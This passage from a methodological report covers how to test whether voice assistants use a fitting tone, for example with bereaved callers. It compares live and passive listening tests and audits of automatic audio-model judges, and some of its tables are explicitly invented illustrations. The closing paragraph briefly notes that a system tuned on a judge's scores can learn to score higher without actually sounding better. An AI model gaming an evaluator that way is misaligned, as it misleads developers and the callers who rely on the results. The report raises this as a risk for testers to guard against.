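Recent studies in which people talk to machines about personal subjects come closer to the bereaved caller's situation, but most change several other things along with the voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by far the largest of these studies, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Some participants discussed a set personal topic each day.

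*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes the instructions for the two voices. The neutral one had to "maintain a neutral tone regardless of the user's emotional state", while the engaging one had to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. This is almost the contrast a tester would want, except that the instructions changed the content of the replies as well as their delivery. Fang and colleagues also measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, but not whether the tone suited the conversation. People talked longest to the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day against 5.6 for the neutral one. They may have liked its tone or its words, or it may have talked more.

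*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 49 people complete everyday tasks with three assistants. The warm assistant answered at once in a clear voice and repaired its errors. The irritated assistant took nine seconds to answer, its audio had background noise and dropouts, and it handled errors silently or unhelpfully. If people felt worse after talking to the irritated assistant, it would be impossible to tell how much its manner contributed, because the delay, poor audio and error handling could also have affected them.

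Ma and colleagues review the weaknesses of questionnaires completed after a session. People give too much weight to the last few moments, forget brief frustrations, and soften criticism out of politeness. In *A Multimodal Conversational Chatbot for Emotional Support and Daily Assistance*, all ten older adults in a pilot reported feeling companionship, which the paper warns may partly reflect novelty. Ratings can also be favourable overall even when a relevant ability scores poorly. Participants in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) gave an Alexa-based agent 3.7 for providing comfort but 2.8 for interpreting their non-verbal expressions.

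The subject of the conversation also affects ratings. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), people talked about emotional topics with an animated digital human and rated its empathy much higher when their own emotions were positive. If a developer lets participants pick cheerful subjects, the assistant will therefore probably score higher than it would on a bereavement line.

*Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) isolated the voice more successfully, but without using live conversation. In the study, 306 psychology students heard staged calls to a suicide helpline. Nine synthetic voices portrayed low, medium or high empathy, and each student rated three. The high-empathy voices scored 0.8 points above the low ones on a ten-point scale, but students couldn't reliably tell the medium ones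 from either. Differences between students accounted for 46% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between the nine voices for only 2.5%. The pattern from the guessing game also appears in this passive test, so live conversation can't be its only cause.

### When a live test is worth its cost

Suppose a live session takes an hour and produces one rating for each of three voices. Thirty participants would need 30 hours, usually with a researcher present, to produce 90 ratings. In a passive test, 30 raters could each judge 40 replies in half an hour, producing 1,200 ratings in 15 hours without supervision. A developer who only wants to choose between two deliveries of a condolence should use the passive test.

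A live test is worth the money when the claim is about something that happens only in conversation, such as whether the assistant detects that a caller has become upset, whether its tone recovers after a misunderstanding, or whether callers stay on the line. It is also useful as a last check before release, after passive tests have been used to screen out the obviously bad deliveries.

For sensitive calls, a tester can't ethically assign half of a group of bereaved callers to a voice she suspects is wrong. Some researchers instead let participants bring their own problems. In *SENSE-7* (2025), participants used an AI agent whenever they felt the need over about four weeks. They could choose to discuss a distressing situation, and they labelled the agent's responses themselves. This method gives participants a real stake in the conversation, but it is defensible only if the assistant has already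 passed other tests and participants can reach a human.

Role play is usually the better choice. Participants in *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026) spoke scripted lines to a virtual agent while acting happy, sad or angry. Most of the lines were neutrally worded, so the agent could detect the emotion only from the voice. For the bank, an actor could receive a situation and a few facts instead of a script, then respond freely to the assistant. Because she isn't actually bereaved, her own rating is weak evidence of how a bereaved caller would feel. But she produces a real exchange, with interruptions and changes of mood, which other people can judge later.

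Bailly and colleagues expect participants' judgments and those of external viewers to complement each other. In the EmojiVoice study, 24 observers sat behind someone who was following a script with a robot assistant, and rated three voices out of 10. The most varied voice scored highest for expressiveness (7.4, against 5.7 for a uniformly pleasant voice) but lower than the pleasant one for suitability (5.3 against 7.0). Everyone heard the voices in the same order, with the pleasant one last, which may have helped it. *I Know You're Listening* (2025), a longer account of the work, adds that the varied voice seemed "judgmental and sassy" as an assistant but merely expressive when it told a story.

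The invented results below are for one role-played call. The actor replayed the recording and marked the moments when the tone bothered her, and 20 bereaved people clicked through it separately.

| Time | What the assistant did | Actor | Outside listeners who clicked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:14 | Said "Thank you for telling me" softly | No mark | 2 of 20 | The delivery suits most people |
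| 1:05 | Asked for the father's name a third time, in a level voice | Marked | 4 of 20 | The actor was annoyed by the recognition error |
| 2:20 | Said "Great, that's all done!" brightly | No mark | 15 of 20 | The actor was relieved to finish, or had stopped listening to the tone |

The third moment is the one to fix first, and the actor's own rating would not have revealed it. To confirm that the delivery was at fault and not the word "Great", the tester can extract that exchange and give it to new raters as an ordinary test item, alongside a softer delivery of the same words. Anyone whose voice is on the recording must consent beforehand to strangers hearing it.

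## Using automatic judges alongside listeners

A developer who changes her assistant every two weeks can't bring back 20 bereaved listeners each time, and she may want scores for thousands of calls. Many developers therefore use an automatic judge, usually a language model that accepts recordings as well as text and answers in writing.

### What the judge receives

For the bereavement line, the developer would send the judge the caller's recording, the assistant's spoken reply and a rubric, which is a written description of what deserves each score. The five-point question about fit could serve as the rubric. The judge returns a score, or a preference if it received two replies, usually with a few sentences of reasoning.

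The instructions for automatic judges often include safeguards. For SpeechParaling-Bench, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro score two replies from 0 to 3 on relevance, fluency and how well the delivery matched the situation, then pick the better one. The model had to cite specific moments in the recordings, which was meant to discourage invented observations. The researchers also randomised the order of the replies because earlier work had found that judges can favour a reply for its position or length.

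Some developers instead use separate programs to transcribe the speech and describe the voices, then have a text-only language model score the written results. They can inspect every step, but the language model receives only a few words describing how the reply sounded.

### When the words give the answer away

The main risk is that the judge infers the tone from the words and never uses the sound. It would then give the bright "Thank you for telling me" the same score as the soft one. The developer might not notice, because the words and the tone agree in most ordinary recordings. For a sad sentence spoken in a sad voice, the judge's scores would still match those of human raters.

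The judge's written reasoning doesn't prove that it used the vocal cues it describes. A model can write that a "warm, gentle tone" suits the caller simply because people often describe such sentences that way. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) read an audio model's reasoning and found that the model relied heavily on the words to imagine a plausible situation, and often overlooked or invented vocal cues.

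An automatic judge can fail to account for how the caller sounds, how the reply sounds, or both. The most careful test so far examines whether judges account for how the caller sounds.

### The August 2026 audit

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, ran what they call counterfactual audits on 11 audio models, changing the user's tone while keeping the words fixed. Each of 189 sentences had two synthetic recordings in different tones, for example one angry and one sad, and two spoken replies, one written for each tone. The judge received one recording and both replies, and chose the more appropriate reply. A judge that used only the words would be right about half the time.

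A harder test used 500 pairs of conversations. The conversations averaged about ten turns. The two conversations in a pair had the same words up to the final reply, but the user became frustrated at a different point in each. The right reply addressed whatever had caused the frustration.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the models. For the third column of results, the judge received both recordings of a sentence and matched each one to its reply.

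| Judge | One recording, no reminder | One recording, told to use only the tone | Both recordings, told to use only the tone | One long conversation, told to track changes in emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 |

Without a reminder to use the tone, the highest score among the 11 models was Gemini 3 Pro's 55.2%. The reminder helped the Gemini models but made little difference to GPT-4o. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when models reply to users instead of judging replies. Telling one model to attend to vocal cues raised its average rating on a test of empathetic dialogue from 3.27 to 4.31 out of 5.

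Gemini 3 Pro could evidently distinguish most of the tones when it received both recordings, but it often failed to use the tone when it received only one. A tester who has built matched and mismatched items has both contexts, so she could give the judge both and ask which one each reply belongs to. A company that monitors real calls can't do this because it has only one recording of each caller.

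Five student annotators took each test in the one-recording format, with 50 items each. On the single sentences, their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%, so the weakest student did no better than Gemini 3 Pro with its reminder. The lowest scores came from non-native English speakers. On the long conversations, the students scored between 88% and 92%, while no model scored above 54.5%. That gap is far too large for ambiguous items to explain, though the recordings of the conversations may have been clearer, since the researchers generated several versions of each turn and kept the one that best conveyed the emotion.

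Miller and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors. They asked each judge to choose which of two emotions a recording expressed and, separately, to pick the right reply when the emotion was written out. When Gemini 3 Pro passed both checks, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. The weakest model's error rate after passing both checks, 51%, is what guessing would produce, so it doesn't show that the model had the necessary skills but failed to combine them.

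The researchers repeated the single-sentence test with human recordings and found a very similar pattern of errors, so synthetic speech probably did not cause them. A more important limit for testers of delivery is that the two replies differed in wording, and the researchers had asked for wording that would let a reader tell which emotion each reply answered. A judge could therefore get every item right from the words alone and still approve the brightly spoken "Thank you for telling me". The results also apply only to the models in the audit, so a tester who uses a newer one has to audit it herself.

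### Hume's comparison with trained raters

*Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 40 voice models, based on over a million human ratings. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published the announcement in July, but the benchmark comes from Hume, a company that advertises its voice evaluations on the same page.

Hume compared leading audio models with trained raters on synthetic speech. The models and raters agreed most on questions with a verifiable answer, such as whether the voice had pronounced a word correctly. They agreed less on more subjective questions, and least on open-ended ones, such as whether a voice suited an acting role. Some models also seemed to infer emotion from the text.

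The company that concluded human evaluation "remains essential" also offers it, but the conclusion is plausible because Miller and colleagues found much the same weakness and were not selling a solution. However, the announcement gives no agreement figures, and people also disagree more about subjective questions. The three linguists in *Beyond Naturalness* agreed better about misplaced stress than about emotional tone. Even an automatic judge as good as a trained rater would therefore agree somewhat less with raters on subjective questions, so the useful comparison is between judge-to-rater and rater-to-rater agreement on the same question.

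### How much the reply's delivery counted in ParaS2S

ParaS2S, from National Taiwan University and ByteDance, tests whether spoken replies suit the user's voice as well as their words. Each synthetic item has two versions, such as a user saying "I just bumped into my ex" in a surprised voice or a sad one. Other items vary whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic, an adult or a child, or a man or a woman.

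Yang and colleagues compared several automatic judges with three experts, who scored replies from 1 to 5. The experts had practised together to align their standards, and the researchers discarded replies on which all three disagreed. One automatic judge was an audio model that received the recordings. The others were versions of a split judge, in which a text-only model always received transcripts of the user and the reply, plus some information about the voices.

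| Information about the user's voice | Information about the reply's voice | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | The recording | 0.618 |
| Correct labels | None | 0.757 |
| Correct labels | An emotion label | 0.731 |
| Correct labels | A description of the tone | 0.776 |
| Labels predicted by software | A description of the tone | 0.723 |

The split judge did better than the audio model even when software identified how the user sounded. Giving the judge an emotion label for the reply made it perform worse, probably because labels such as "happy" and "sad" don't cover tones such as "reassuring" or "apologetic".

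The second row matters most for anyone testing delivery. The judge reached 0.757 without any information about how the reply sounded, and adding a description of the tone raised this only to 0.776. Nearly all of its agreement with the experts came from the user's labels and the words of the reply, so the 0.776 is weak evidence that the judge evaluates spoken delivery.

The experts' ratings varied with delivery. Four synthesisers spoke the same replies, so only the voices differed, and the experts' averages for them ranged from 3.97 to 4.47. The judge ranked the four in the same order, but its averages ranged only from 4.46 to 4.65, a gap of 0.19 points compared with the experts' 0.50.

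Yang and colleagues also point out that the judge and the experts ranked all eight sources of replies in the same order, except for one swap. But one source was deliberately bad and scored below 1.3 with both, while the four synthesisers had an advantage because their replies were written with the correct labels. The other three, all dialogue models, often gave similar replies to both versions of an item, which could earn a 5 for one version and a 1 for the other, so their averages were near 3.

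### Lenient raters or a strict rubric?

The researchers then asked ten people who hadn't seen the rubric how naturally each reply fitted the user's speech. These lay raters ranked the systems in broadly the same order as the automatic judge, but their average scores were higher than the judge's for almost every system. The exception was a model that Yang and colleagues had trained with demonstrations and then with rewards based on the judge. It scored 2.03 points higher than its original version with the judge, and 1.60 points higher with the lay raters. The improvement was real, but the judge's scores probably overstated it, although part of the difference could also arise because the raters heard only a sample of the items.

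Yang and colleagues suggest that untrained people miss subtle deviations, for instance by hearing a slightly sad voice as neutral, and that ordinary users may therefore tolerate deviations that the benchmark penalizes. But lay raters could instead have heard the deviation and not minded, in which case the rubric is stricter than people want.

The published scores allow a rough test of whether lay raters differed from the experts only because they missed cues. If so, they should be more lenient than the experts about emotion and sarcasm, which can be subtle, but not about age and gender, which most people can hear. The table averages the scores of the three dialogue models that both groups rated: GPT-4o's voice mode, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice.

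| What differed in the user's voice | Automatic judge | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 3.63 | 2.54 | 3.77 |
| Sarcasm | 2.82 | 2.47 | 3.00 |
| Age | 2.73 | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Gender | 2.95 | 3.57 | 3.42 |

The researchers' explanation fits the results for emotion, where lay raters were over a point more lenient than experts, and for gender, where they were slightly stricter. It doesn't fit the results for age, because a child's voice is easy to recognise and lay raters were still about 0.6 points more lenient. When a child asked how to buy stocks, some lay raters may have noticed the child's voice and still thought ordinary instructions were a fine reply.

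The gender scores suggest that the rubric, or the way the judge model applied it, was too strict. Both groups of people, including the experts who had designed the rubric, scored these replies about half a point higher than the judge did. In one example, a user asks for help choosing gym clothes, and the reference answers recommend sports bras to a woman and tank tops to a man, though many people would accept advice that suited anyone.

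The emotion scores are harder to explain. The judge was given the correct label for the user's emotion, so it can't have misidentified the emotion, but it scored the replies about as high as the lay raters did. The experts may have heard faults in the delivery that the tone descriptions left out, or they may have scored more strictly than their rubric required. The experts and lay raters also rated different samples, with 200 prompts per category for the experts and 30 for the lay raters, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

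Both explanations are probably partly right. A tester could tell them apart by asking lay raters, after each rating, how the user had sounded. Raters who answer correctly but still gave the reply a 4 don't share the rubric's standard, while those who answer wrongly missed the cue. Scores from raters who missed the cue are weak evidence of how real callers would react, because a caller already knows how she feels.

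### A perfect correlation with five systems

Liu and colleagues checked SpeechParaling-Bench by having people choose the better reply in 416 pairs. The system rankings based on human choices and on Gemini's choices had a correlation of 0.90 for Chinese and 1.00 for English. Each ranking had only five systems, so these high correlations are limited evidence of agreement.

Five systems can be ranked in 120 different orders. A correlation of 0.90 means that two neighbouring systems swapped places, and five of the 120 orders would give at least that result. A judge that ranked the systems at random would therefore score 0.90 or higher about 4% of the time. The judge's ranking is very unlikely to be random, but beating chance is a weak test. The Chinese systems were also far apart, with overall scores from 14 to 71 out of 100, so even a crude judge could have put most of them in order.

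A correlation between rankings doesn't show how often the judge and the human raters chose the same winner on individual pairs. A judge could be wrong about a third of the pairs and still rank the systems correctly, if its errors were spread evenly. The 416 pairs also came from all three of the benchmark's tasks, two of which require a model to read a sentence in a specified way and don't test whether the speech fits a conversation.

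In the conversational task, the judge received a transcript of the user's speech and a written label for the user's tone instead of the recording, so it didn't have to work out how the user sounded. The label was a sensible precaution, because Gemini 3 Pro often failed to act on the user's tone in the audit. But the correlations can't be used to support a judge that has to infer tone from the recording.

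### A specialised judge and its human check

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoS*, trained a judge to score the emotional quality of spoken replies from 1 (incoherent or mechanical) to 4 (excellent). On about 4,000 synthetic dialogues, the judge gave exactly the right score 83.8% of the time. Six graduate students averaged 86.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.0% and GPT-4o Audio 52.6%.

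The "right" score came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that wrote four replies of different quality for each user and graded them. Experts selected the test dialogues, partly for high agreement among annotators, but the students' 86.0% still measures how well they reproduced the intended grades. EmoS was trained on about 70,000 examples from the same process and scored higher than the students on five of the ten task types. It may have learned patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1's output as well as how to recognise a good reply.

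The comparison with human scores is more informative. Four experts independently scored conversations from YouTube, and the researchers kept the 531 on which at least three experts agreed. EmoS matched the experts' score 62.9% of the time, compared with 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.0% for GPT-4o Audio. EmoS was clearly the most accurate judge tested, but it still disagreed with the experts on more than a third of the conversations, even though the set excluded the ones people found hardest to agree on.

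Those scores cover the words and the delivery together. The scale's general definition gives a factually correct but detached reply a 2 and an empathetic one a 3, and a reader could often tell them apart from a transcript. The human check therefore supports using EmoS to judge whole replies, but it doesn't show that EmoS can judge whether the bright "Thank you for telling me" is worse than the soft one.

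### Validating a judge

A tester who wants an automatic judge of delivery has to check it on recordings where the words give the judge no clue to the right answer. A label-matching score, like WavBench's, would not be enough even if the judge identified every emotion correctly. The following steps use listening-test items and human ratings that the tester may already have.

1. **Give the judge the same words in different deliveries.** Play it the soft and bright versions of "Thank you for telling me" after the bereaved caller, then do the same with several other sentences. Include only pairs on which human raters clearly preferred one version. Submit each item more than once, because a model may not return the same score every time.
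2. **Run a transcript-only control.** Send the same rubric with the words alone. If these scores agree with the human ratings almost as well as the scores from the recordings do, the judge adds little about delivery.
3. **Swap the contexts.** Place each recording after both the good news and the bad news, as in the crossed design for human raters. Also keep the caller's words fixed and change her tone, using sentences such as "I got my results this morning".
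4. **Compare scores item by item as well as system by system.** Report how many of the replies that people rejected also received a low score from the judge.
5. **Have people review the low scores.** They should also hear a random sample of the replies that passed.

The invented averages below show how the first three steps separate two judges. The human ratings are those from the earlier crossed design.

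| What the judge received | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delivery after bad news | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Bright delivery after bad news | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Soft delivery after good news | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Bright delivery after good news | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Transcript only, bad news | Not asked | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Transcript only, good news | Not asked | 4.0 | 4.4 |

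Human raters scored matched items 1.6 points higher on average than mismatched ones. The difference was 1.4 points for Judge A and 0.1 for Judge B, whose scores hardly change when it receives no sound. On matched items alone, both judges came within 0.2 points of the human averages. Most of a good assistant's replies are matched items, so a check on ordinary calls could easily miss that Judge B barely distinguishes matched items from mismatched ones.

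Item-level agreement can also be misleading, because failures are rare. Suppose people reject 10 of 100 replies, and the judge gives low scores to four of those 10 and to four of the 90 that people accepted. It agrees with people on 90 replies but misses six of the 10 failures. A judge that approved every reply would also agree on 90. The tester should therefore report the share of failures that the judge caught, here 40%, and the share of its low scores that people confirmed, here 50%.

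As with a small screening panel, only a random sample of the replies that passed shows how many failures the judge missed. In another invented example, the judge gives 60 of 1,000 replies a low score, and people confirm 35 of those as failures. They also listen to a random 200 of the 940 that passed and reject six, or 3%. That suggests the judge missed about 28 failures, so it caught only 35 of about 63. The estimate is rough, since six in 200 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 60 missed failures. If sensitive calls are a small part of the traffic, the tester should take a separate, larger sample of them, because the 200 may include hardly any bereaved callers.

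The tester should record the judge's exact version, the rubric and the full instructions, and repeat the checks whenever any of them changes. She also needs to withhold some items from anyone using the judge's scores to improve the assistant, because a system can learn to score higher without sounding better, as it can with an automatic emotion score. Only new human ratings of those items can show how much of the improvement in the judge's scores a caller would hear.
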